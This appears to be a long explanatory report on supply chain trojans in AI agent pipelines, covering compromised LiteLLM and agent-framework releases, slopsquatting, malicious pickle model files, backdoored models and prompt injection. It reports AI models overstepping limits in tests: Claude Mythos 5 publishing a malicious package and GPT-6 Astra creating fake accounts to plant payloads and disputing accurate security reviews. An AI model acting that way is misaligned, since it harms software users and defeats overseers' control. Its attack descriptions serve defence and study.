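# Supply chain trojans in AI agent pipelines

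## What a supply chain trojan is and how an AI agent comes to run one

A supply chain trojan is malicious logic inside a third-party component, which can be a software package, a language model, a tool or a remote service. The component works as advertised, so it passes ordinary checks, but when some condition is met it also does something for an attacker, such as sending out passwords.

Supply chain trojans are older than AI, but AI agents create more opportunities for them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, software carries them out, and the results go back to the model. People use agents to write software, search company documents, send mail and manage cloud accounts. Many of an agent's parts come from strangers, and several of those parts can act on the user's machine or accounts.

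### One request through a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build. The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that sends it context and executes its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This harness runs on the developer's machine and assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a description of the working folder and, last, the developer's message. Users often extend the harness with skills, which are downloadable instructions for a task, often bundled with scripts. The instructions shape what the model does, and the agent can run the scripts.

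The harness then sends the prompt over the network to a model. The destination is configurable, and Codex works with any service that implements the same interface. Many developers point their agent at an API router, a service that passes requests and replies between an agent and one or more model providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the advantages as one place to manage keys, easy switching between models, lower cost, and a fallback when a provider fails.

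The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router therefore has the prompts, tool results, model replies and any credentials in the traffic as plain text. The router can alter any of it, and the agent has no way to tell the provider's reply from a substitute. The router's operator isn't necessarily the attacker. In the LiteLLM compromise, which *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) discusses, the malicious code was in the relay software itself.

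Next, the model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, function or outside service. The model only produces text, so it can affect the developer's machine only because the harness carries out its tool calls. Developers who use a commercial service rely on that company's model, while those who download an open model from a registry (a public site that distributes components) rely on whoever uploaded the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves.

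Suppose the model outputs a shell command that installs a missing package and reruns the build. The harness executes the command, which, as Xie and colleagues point out, has the same authority as the developer. The package's code now runs on the machine as well.

The model might instead call a tool from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that locally installed MCP servers run with the user's privileges and network access, yet users typically vet a tool only by its name, description, and input and output formats, without reading its code. The harness doesn't necessarily restrict the tool either. The sandbox that Bolin describes covers Codex's own shell tool but not tools from MCP servers, which have to supply their own guardrails.

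Finally, the harness appends the tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model outputs a message to the user instead of a tool call. One request can involve hundreds of tool calls, so a single sentence from a developer may set off a long series of commands, installations and network requests, most of which pass through other people's code.

### Carrier, trigger and payload

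Every supply chain trojan has three parts. The carrier is the component it travels in. The trigger is the condition that activates it, such as a date, a phrase or a feature of the environment. The payload is what it does once activated. In an example from *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), the carrier is a calculator plugin, the trigger is a certain kind of prompt, and the payload is unauthorised actions carried out with the agent's privileges.

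In computer security, a trojan horse is a program with a hidden function behind a useful one. The *trojan horse* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security glossary adds that the hidden function sometimes works by exploiting the legitimate authorisations of whoever runs the program. This matters a great deal for agents, because the attacker doesn't have to break into anything if the victim's own permissions already allow what the attack needs.

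What makes a trojan hard to find is its behaviour when the trigger is absent. Write *C₀* for the honest original, *C* for the trojaned version, and *T* for the set of situations that contain the trigger. The general condition is then:

- for every situation *x* outside *T*, *C*(*x*) = *C₀*(*x*);
- for situations inside *T*, *C* runs the payload.

A test can reveal the difference only if it includes a member of *T*. NIST's *trojan* entry, which covers machine learning, therefore requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation. A common trigger would degrade the system's ordinary performance and make its users suspicious.

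The payload can take two forms. In a tool, it is usually a side effect. Yuan and colleagues define a trojaned tool as one that has the same interface as a benign original and returns the same output for every possible input. It differs only in taking a covert action during the call, such as probing the local network or sending data out. Their test tools run the payload at every call, so using the tool is enough to trigger it. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools for agents, found the same pattern in its trojan examples, where the malicious part is a small piece of secondary logic added beside working code.

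In a model or a router, the payload is in the output. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when its trigger is present. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) gives the usual formal account, in which a function *τ* inserts the trigger into an input, and the attacker wants the model to give a chosen answer on *τ*(*x*) while performing as well as before on ordinary inputs. The equality in the general condition holds only approximately for a model, because training a backdoor into it changes the weights and can shift other answers slightly. The attack success rate measures the first goal as the share of triggered cases in which the payload runs.

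An output payload can still be invisible to the user. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored model that issues a malicious tool call when the trigger appears and writes a normal reply that never mentions the call. The trigger can also be something only the attacker can produce. In the definition in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), the procedure that plants the backdoor also returns a secret key, which a second procedure uses to activate the backdoor.

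### Vulnerabilities and prompt injection

Unlike an ordinary vulnerability, a trojan is planted on purpose. Accidental flaws are common in this field. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution in 11 frameworks for building applications on language models. An outsider still had to discover each of those flaws and find a way to reach it, but whoever plants a trojan already knows where it is and controls what triggers it.

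Trojans also need a different remedy from vulnerabilities. The usual advice for a vulnerability is to install the maintainer's next release, but if a trojan came from the maintainer's account, that release may be worse.

Prompt injection is an attack in which hostile text causes an uncompromised model to do something its user never asked for. In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks an agent to find popular Python projects and set one up. The agent picks a project whose introductory file contains a line telling AI systems to download and run a program. The model treats the line as an instruction, and the shell tool runs the resulting command. Both components work as their makers intended. The fault lies in mixing untrusted text with instructions and executing the result unchecked.

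A trojan in a tool's code doesn't have to persuade the model, because the code runs whether or not the model reads anything suspicious. (Hostile instructions in a tool's description or replies, known as tool poisoning, count as prompt injection.) The same file can deliver both an attack that depends on the model following instructions and one that depends on code being executed. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of attacks on agents, records these as two separate attacks. That seems right, because a filter for hostile text may stop the first but can't stop the second.

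Backdoored models are harder to distinguish from prompt injection because their trigger may also arrive as text. Testing the same text on a clean copy of the model settles most cases. If the text still causes the harm, it was an injection; otherwise, the fault was in the original model's weights.

### From insertion to activation

The moment when an attacker plants a trojan and the moment when it does harm can lie weeks apart, on different machines, in the hands of people who have never heard of each other. Truong-Le and colleagues describe attacks on agents as a lifecycle of six stages:

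1. **Insertion.** The attacker places malicious content in a package, skill, tool description, web page or other artifact.
2. **Exposure and selection.** The agent meets it, through a registry search, an installation, browsing or a message from another agent.
3. **Interpretation and planning.** The model may treat the content as an instruction, as evidence or as coming from an authority.
4. **Activation and action.** The content causes an effect, such as a command, a changed file or stolen data.
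5. **Persistence and propagation.** The attack survives in memory, dependencies or installed components, or spreads to other agents.
6. **Detection, containment and recovery.** Defenders find it, limit the damage and clean up.

The scheme covers attacks of all kinds, but a trojan in code can skip the third stage. Once the harness has installed a poisoned package, the attack can proceed without any decision by the model.

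The gap between the first and fourth stages varies with the carrier. Of the 284 attacks in the review, 22 entered through a skill's files and activated when code or a build ran. Another 11 entered the same way but activated on installation, loading or update. Thirteen sat in a model's weights, in an adapter (a small file of extra weights) or in a chat template (a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads) until a trigger matched. These are counts of attacks researchers have written about, and give little evidence of how often each attack happens in practice.

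There is little research on the long gaps. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers by how long an attack takes to unfold and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions or stay dormant in a model's weights until triggered. Chu's search ended in April 2026, and one author did all the sorting. But a later benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, with more than 24,000 trojaned tool instances, also leaves delayed and conditional triggers to future work.

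Two attacks on conventional software show how long the gap can be and how much effort attackers will put into it. The first used Orion, SolarWinds' software for monitoring computer networks. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reported that Orion updates from March to May 2020 contained a backdoor, carried SolarWinds' valid digital signature and came from its download site. According to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate*, the attackers had added a few harmless-looking lines to an existing file, and these ran almost 4,000 lines of malicious code.

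After installation, the code waited 12 to 14 days. It then checked that it was running inside the real Orion program on a machine joined to a corporate network, and stayed inactive if it found certain security tools. It contacted the attackers' servers only after passing these checks, disguising its traffic as Orion's own, and then accepted commands to run programs and move files. FireEye disclosed the campaign in December 2020, about nine months after the first of those updates.

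The second attack targeted XZ Utils, a compression library used across most versions of Linux. An account named Jia Tan spent over two years earning the maintainer's trust, then published two backdoored releases in early 2024. Freund (2024) disclosed the backdoor in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* after investigating why failed remote logins had slowed from 0.3 seconds to 0.8. Part of the backdoor existed only in the packaged release files, so someone reading the project's public source code would have missed it. The backdoor altered the build only on certain Linux systems and only when someone was building an official-style package, and at run time it looked for signs of debugging tools.

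The payload let whoever held a particular private key control affected machines through their login service. The first backdoored version caused crashes, and the malicious code was changed in the second to avoid them, so users who updated promptly got a more reliable backdoor. Freund discovered the backdoor before most Linux distributions had shipped either version widely. His discovery depended a good deal on luck and on his noticing a half-second delay.

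### What agents change

The SolarWinds and XZ Utils attacks did not require AI. A trojaned package behaves much the same whether or not the machine has an agent on it, but agents change the conditions around the package.

When a chatbot's answer contains a bad command, a person still has to copy it and run it. A coding agent's answer may consist of file edits, shell commands and changes to a project's dependencies, which the harness carries out. Xie and colleagues note that one altered shell command is enough to give an attacker code execution on the developer's machine. Models and routers can therefore carry a trojan in a way that a source of text alone cannot.

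Agents also hold credentials. Dehghantanha lists access tokens for outside services and database passwords among the assets at stake, along with any private documents the agent can retrieve. A tool that receives this material during normal work can leak it easily, since the agent hands it over without the attacker's prompting. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) argues that a trojan in a signed tool is among the most direct attacks on an agent, because the attacker only has to publish the tool or an update to it.

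The agent may also choose the components itself. In Dehghantanha's example, the user asks for a popular project, and the agent picks one, copies it and runs its setup without anyone checking the name or the code. The choice can change after it is made. Bolin notes that an MCP server may alter the list of tools it offers mid-conversation, and Xie and colleagues describe routers that swap the package name in an installation command for a malicious lookalike.

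The last change is in supervision. Many harnesses can ask the user to approve each action, but people tire of this quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

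The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for a product change, so the true figure for careful developers may be higher. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 the company made it the default for most individual and team plans, replacing step-by-step approval.

That is a clear improvement for dangerous commands but not for trojaned tools. The person and the classifier both judge the tool call, and a call to a trojaned tool looks the same as a call to the legitimate one. If the developer wants a weather forecast or a database query, the request is reasonable and approving it is correct. The payload runs afterwards, inside code that neither the person nor the classifier has examined.

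## Malicious releases of software packages

The simplest way to get a trojan onto an agent's machine is to put it in a package that the machine would install anyway. In 2026 attackers did this twice with LiteLLM, software for running an API router, and once with Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building agents. All three attacks relied on the normal update process.

### How a package reaches an agent

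A package is a bundle of code that other programs can reuse. Python packages mostly come from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript packages from one called npm. A developer or an agent installs a package by giving the package's name to a package manager, such as pip for Python, which downloads it along with any other packages it depends on.

Much of a project's code arrives through direct dependencies, which its developers chose, and indirect dependencies, which are installed because another package needs them. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, cite a finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. They add that developers mostly judge packages by reputation rather than reviewing the code.

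Many projects accept a range of versions of the packages they depend on. Suppose an agent framework requires LiteLLM 1.80 or later. Someone who installs the framework on Monday gets 1.82.6, the newest release at the time. If an attacker publishes 1.82.7 on Tuesday, the same command on a clean machine installs 1.82.7, even though the framework hasn't changed. Automated builds often start from a clean machine, so they can install a new release within minutes of its publication. Pinning, which means requiring one exact version, prevents this.

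A package's code can run at different times. Some packages include a setup script that runs during installation. Others run only when a program imports them, or loads them for use. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package that ran on import. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never imports the package.

The third moment is when Python starts. A package can add a small startup file to the folder that holds Python's installed packages. Python then runs the import lines in that file at every launch, even if the program being launched doesn't use the package. A coding agent may trigger these lines many times in a single task as it starts Python to run scripts and tests.

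### LiteLLM in March 2026

The LiteLLM attack began with Trivy, a scanner that developers use to find security flaws in their software. According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system, so builds set to use an older, trusted version ran the attackers' code too. That code stole credentials from the build machines. Over the next few days the attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, spread to dozens of npm packages and to tools from another security company, Checkmarx.

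LiteLLM's automated build also ran Trivy, a security scanner. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) identifies three weaknesses that exposed the company's PyPI publishing token. The build didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Any step could therefore read those credentials, including Trivy, which didn't need the token.

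At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, without changing the project's public source code. They had put the malicious code in the proxy module, which relays requests to model providers, so it ran only when a program imported that module. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* puts the upload of 1.82.8 at 10:52. This version had the same payload but added a startup file, so starting any Python program on the machine ran it.

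The payload searched the machine for cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines), database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, command history and the secrets that build systems use. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address chosen to look like LiteLLM's own. It then installed a background service that kept checking for more programs to download and run. On machines with access to Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters of computers, it could also spread to the rest of the cluster.

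A bug in the startup file exposed the attack. The file launched a second Python process to run the payload, but that process read the same startup file and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. *Anatomy of a Supply Chain Attack* recounts that this happened to Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch, who was testing an MCP plugin for the code editor Cursor when LiteLLM was installed as an indirect dependency.

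McMahon traced the crash with help from Claude, Anthropic's model. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes the transcript, in which Claude confirms the malicious file in a fresh download from PyPI and suggests who should be told. At 12:44 UTC the attackers flooded the public disclosure thread with automated comments and used hijacked maintainer accounts to close it, but PyPI had already received its first report.

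Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that better-written malware would have gone on stealing secrets unnoticed. This is plausible, at least for a while, since the discovery, as with XZ Utils, depended on the attackers' clumsiness and on one person investigating a misbehaving machine.

### How long, how many and when

Accounts of the March attack disagree on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, the step that stops people from installing a package. The first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the versions another 1 hour and 12 minutes later.

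The quarantine came at about 13:11 UTC, going by PyPI's figure, which is the better one because PyPI carried out the quarantine itself. PyPI's timeline also fits the discovery, which Integrity360 dates to 11:48 UTC, already 69 minutes after the first upload. McMahon could still download the bad version after the discovery.

The download counts differ mainly because they cover different periods. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads of the two versions in 46 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole window. The rates are about 1,020 and 780 downloads a minute, close enough for both counts to be roughly right for their periods.

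Neither number is a count of victims, because one build system can download the same package many times in an hour, and a machine with version 1.82.7 installed was safe unless something imported the proxy module.

PyPI also describes the malware as running on install. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) agrees with Datadog on a more precise account, in which both versions ran when a program imported the proxy module and 1.82.8 also ran whenever Python started. The distinction matters a lot for 1.82.7, because many programs use LiteLLM without its proxy, but hardly at all for 1.82.8, since the next Python process would run the malware anyway.

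The attack spread this fast because so many projects install whatever version is newest. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations did so. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had version requirements that allowed the malicious release, so people could have received the malware through them without choosing LiteLLM. Allowing newer versions isn't necessarily careless, because exact pins in a shared package delay security fixes and cause conflicts when two packages require different versions of a third.

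### LiteLLM again in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, with isolated build steps and short-lived credentials. On 21 October attackers published another malicious version anyway.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the malicious release to a mistake in May. An employee posted a configuration file to a public code repository, and the file contained the master key to LiteLLM's agent platform, an experimental system in which AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

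An attacker used the key on 10 October. The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes, and the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. This token gave the attacker full control of every repository, which they used to steal tokens from two engineers. Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office, but the company had relaxed this rule that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker pointed the release system at a malicious repository, started a release as one engineer and approved it as the other.

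LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0. It stayed on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. The official Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software, carried the malware until 14:20. Users of the Docker images had been safe in March because the images pinned their dependencies.

In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found a credential stealer and a remote-access program in the package, both of which ran every time Python started. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the stealer also took tokens for AI coding tools and the model providers' keys from LiteLLM's own database. Jensen and Wang likewise report that inside the company's systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI models.

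This attack was possible because of an excessively powerful token on an agent platform. The platform's agents needed permission to propose code changes, but their token gave them all the permissions of the organisation's owner.

### Microsoft's agent-framework

Four weeks later, on 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of agent-framework on PyPI, 33 minutes apart. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) compiles reports from eight security companies. By the next day, PyPI had quarantined both versions, but it was still unclear how the attackers had gained publishing access.

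Both releases added a startup file that ran a credential stealer whenever Python started, including when pip started it. One file's name suggested package metadata, and the other's suggested a diagnostic tool. Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026) lists the targets as credentials for Azure (Microsoft's cloud service), GitHub's build system and other automated builds.

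The stealer in 1.26.1 took credentials it found on disk. On an Azure machine or in an Azure build, it also used the machine's own identity to request new access tokens from the platform. A victim who replaces every stored password may therefore miss some of what the attackers took.

| Release (all 2026) | Published (UTC) | When the payload ran | How the attackers could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
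| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | 24 March, 10:39 | Import of the proxy module | PyPI token stolen through Trivy |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | 24 March, 10:52 | Every Python start, or import of the proxy module | The same token |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October, about 11:40 | Every Python start | Stolen GitHub tokens |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 17 November | Every Python start | Unknown as of 18 November |
| agent-framework 1.26.2 | 17 November, 33 minutes after 1.26.1 | Every Python start | Unknown as of 18 November |

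In March, the attackers started with a narrow trigger and widened it within 15 minutes. The later attacks used the wide trigger from the start.

The payloads in the LiteLLM and agent-framework attacks both ran almost immediately. The attacks are trojans in the sense that a working package carried a hidden payload, but Python starting up is barely a trigger, and a test on any ordinary machine would have set off the payload. The attackers exploited users' existing trust in a familiar name and its next release. These cases are therefore good evidence that hijacking trust works, but they provide little evidence about long dormancy.

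The same people may be able to write more selective code. On 22 March, TeamPCP's servers were distributing a script that checked a machine's time zone and language settings, then wiped the machine if it appeared to be in Iran and installed a backdoor otherwise. Other malicious PyPI packages activate only in certain environments, but the LiteLLM attackers seem to have preferred speed, which was probably sensible because their stolen token could stop working at any moment.

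### Agents that install the wrong package

An agent can also bring in malware by installing the wrong package, even when nobody has hijacked anything. One cause is that language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker registers a package under one of those names, anyone who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code. Researchers call this slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models invent package names, using five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each model answered about 40,000 programming questions. Churilov looked up the packages in PyPI and npm and counted a name as invented if no such package existed when the model produced it.

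Churilov found that 3.6–5.0% of package mentions, depending on the model, referred to packages that did not exist. A 2024 study that used the same questions found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model Churilov tested, did about as well as the others. But the best model in the 2024 study already had a rate of 3.6%, so the best models have improved little since then.

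All five models generated the same 104 nonexistent package names. An attacker who registered one could reach customers of several AI companies at once, although the registries block some of the names.

Few people seem to have registered invented package names. Of 2,282 such names, 25 became real packages within about six months. At least one of these contained malware, and researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using them. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public throughout this period, which allowed a test of whether publishing names leads people to register them. Publication had no visible effect, but the test could have detected only a very large one, a rise in the share of names registered from about 1% to more than 10%.

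The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Churilov tested answers to single questions, with no agent acting on them. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for the right one, so an invented name does little harm until someone registers it. The agent can then install the package without getting an error.

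### Misleading setup instructions

The second cause is that agents follow a project's setup instructions, and anyone who can edit the project's documentation can change them. Bagmar and Saraf gave agents plain requests to install projects that each contained one trap, such as a misspelled package name or the address of an untrusted registry. They tested nine combinations of harness and model, and counted a trap as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything.

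Agents almost always caught obvious misspellings of package names. Whether they caught subtler ones, such as a real name with its hyphen missing, depended on the combination of model and harness. Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness caught all 30, while Cursor's agent installed 28 of 30. Agents didn't become more suspicious when there were more misspelled names. When Bagmar and Saraf put 377 of them in a single file, three of the nine combinations caught the problem in every run and three never did.

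Bad package sources were much harder to detect. A project can direct pip to a second registry besides PyPI, and many companies do this for their private packages. If both registries offer a package with the same name, pip installs the higher version, so the owner of the second registry can replace a well-known package. When the project's list of dependencies included the address of such a registry, seven of the nine combinations missed it in at least seven of ten runs.

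The harness mattered as much as the model. With an untrusted registry running on the same machine, Opus 4.8 caught the trap in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot. With a registry on an outside website, Copilot did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the trap in all 10 runs in Copilot and in none of 10 in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to a checkpoint before Claude Code runs a command, and the second to security guidance in Copilot's standing instructions. If they are right, a safety score for a model alone is of little use in predicting what it will install.

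These models can do the necessary checks. In runs where Opus refused, it downloaded the suspicious package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected passwords and keys. In a failed run, Sonnet did not inspect the package and reported that setup was complete. In 68 of the 91 cases where an agent installed a wrongly named package, it flagged the problem only afterwards, when the package's code could already have run.

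Reminders helped, but only with the danger they covered. Telling OpenAI's coding models to check names and sources raised their detection of the hidden registry from 0% to as much as 93%, but had no effect on whether they installed versions with published security flaws. A separate instruction about vulnerable versions raised Sonnet's refusals to install them from 2 in 10 runs to 10 in 10. Several differences in this study are the largest possible, but with only ten runs, the smaller ones don't mean much.

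### Agents that publish malicious packages

AI agents can plant malware as well as receive it. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test in 2026. The testers had told the model that it was working in a simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers this case and three others in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

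The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own security incident and built an evaluation around such cases. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models a difficult hacking exercise with a fixed list of permitted targets. In the main runs, the model started with a summary of many failed attempts, and internet access appeared to be open. Other language models simulated everything it contacted, so no real system was at risk.

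GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver a malicious payload to an outside open-source project in 29% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios, in 0%. In a typical attack, the model identified an open-source component that its target used, wrote malicious code for it, created a fake GitHub account and asked the maintainer to accept the change. Some runs stalled when the model couldn't get past the simulated sign-up checks, so the rates might have been higher with more time.

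In some runs, GPT-6 Astra submitted harmless contributions before the malicious one, or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The first tactic resembles the slow campaign against XZ Utils, and an agent that can run many such campaigns in parallel would remove much of the effort they require.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced attempted attacks. On the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early testing, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver a payload in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the model tried in 4 of 49 runs.

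On the same ten scenarios, the model asked for permission in 82% of runs. The reply was always the same automated message to proceed using its best judgement, and the model treated this as approval in 44% of runs. Many agent setups send such messages to keep a model working, and their operators probably don't think of them as permission.

The 29% isn't a forecast for ordinary use, because AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block such activity and chose situations likely to tempt a model. GPT-6 Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, and sometimes gave that as its reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues think this suspicion may explain part of the behaviour, but they point to runs in which the model attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. A model that attacks only what it believes to be fake would still be dangerous, as Claude Mythos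 5 also had reason to think its surroundings were fake, yet its package ended up in a real repository.

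## Code and instructions hidden in downloaded model files

Developers download open models from a registry, usually Hugging Face, much as they download packages from PyPI. The download can contain programs as well as weights. Some of these programs run when the model loads and others run every time someone uses it, so an attacker can plant a trojan without changing the weights.

### What a model download contains

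The weights take up nearly all the space, often many gigabytes, but they are useless without several smaller parts. A configuration file describes the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, so the loading software can arrange the weights correctly. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the short pieces a model reads and produces. Models built for conversation include a chat template. Some models also come with Python files because the standard loading software can't build them without extra code.

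The file format determines how a download stores these parts. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides formats into those that store only a few fixed kinds of data and those that store instructions the loading software must carry out to rebuild the model.

### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, belongs to the second group. PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, puts pickle files inside its model files, according to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

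A pickle file is a small program. When someone loads a model from one, Python rebuilds the model by running the file's instructions one at a time. Some instructions import a function or class from elsewhere on the machine, and others call what the file has imported. Legitimate models need both, since rebuilding a layer means importing the layer's class and calling it. But the same instructions can also import a function that runs system commands and call it with text the attacker chose.

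The attacker's code therefore runs during loading, before anyone uses the model, with the permissions of whoever loaded the file. The remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including some published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (2025) had found that 21% of models existed only in pickle form and that monthly downloads of pickle models were rising. Qin and colleagues counted only new repositories, which may explain their lower figure.

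### Malicious pickle files on Hugging Face

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported malicious pickle models that Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimates that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months. The researchers thought the models looked more like a trial of a new method than a serious campaign. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner's handling of broken pickle files.

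A cruder case followed in March 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), a personal page and the only source for the case, describes a repository presented as a Qwen2 language model. It contained no real weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine. It was downloaded 108 times in three days. This was not strictly a trojan, because the advertised model didn't exist, but a victim would have discovered that only after the code had run.

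Picklescan looks mainly at which functions a file imports and compares them with lists of safe and dangerous ones, so it misses some malicious files and flags some harmless ones. ReversingLabs notes that other researchers have found dangerous functions missing from the dangerous list. Qin and colleagues found that Picklescan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, because harmless models sometimes need dangerous functions too. Their own scanner, DITTO, also examines how a file uses each import. On their benchmark, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, although they chose the test files themselves.

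Warnings don't necessarily keep people from using a model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched open-source code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged, many of them for unsafe loading. They found 3,757 of the models named in more than 5,000 repositories. In the recurring patterns of code around those names, they found no step that checked where a model came from. A flag doesn't prove that anyone planted anything, so the 3,757 models can't all be counted as trojans, but their use shows that a planted model could spread widely after a scanner had flagged it.

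### What safetensors fixes

Hugging Face introduced the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file holds the weights as plain arrays of numbers with a description of their sizes, and contains no instructions for Python to run. Hugging Face also released a tool that automatically converts PyTorch models to the format. *PickleBall* notes that publishers often leave the old pickle file in the repository beside the converted one.

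People who still need pickle files can use a restricted loader, such as PyTorch's weights-only mode, which permits only functions on an approved list. Some harmless models won't load this way. Qin and colleagues report that the restricted loader PickleBall rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

Safetensors protects only the step that reads the weights, so any Python files that come with a model can still do anything. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs these files only if the user turns on a setting for remote code. Santos (2026) studied such models on five sharing platforms and treats this setting as a serious risk, and many companies forbid it.

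Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw in the Transformers library that let a model's configuration file run code even when the user had disabled remote code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the flaw first appeared in a version released in August 2025 and stayed in the library for six months. Pluto estimates that the affected versions were downloaded 232 million times in that period. Fewer machines were exposed than that figure suggests, because the flaw affected only those with a particular extra package.

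Safetensors also does nothing about behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights, or about the chat template.

### What a chat template does at each call

An agent's harness keeps a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The system message holds standing instructions from whoever set up the agent. User messages hold requests, and other messages hold the model's replies and the results of tool calls. The model reads all these messages as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next.

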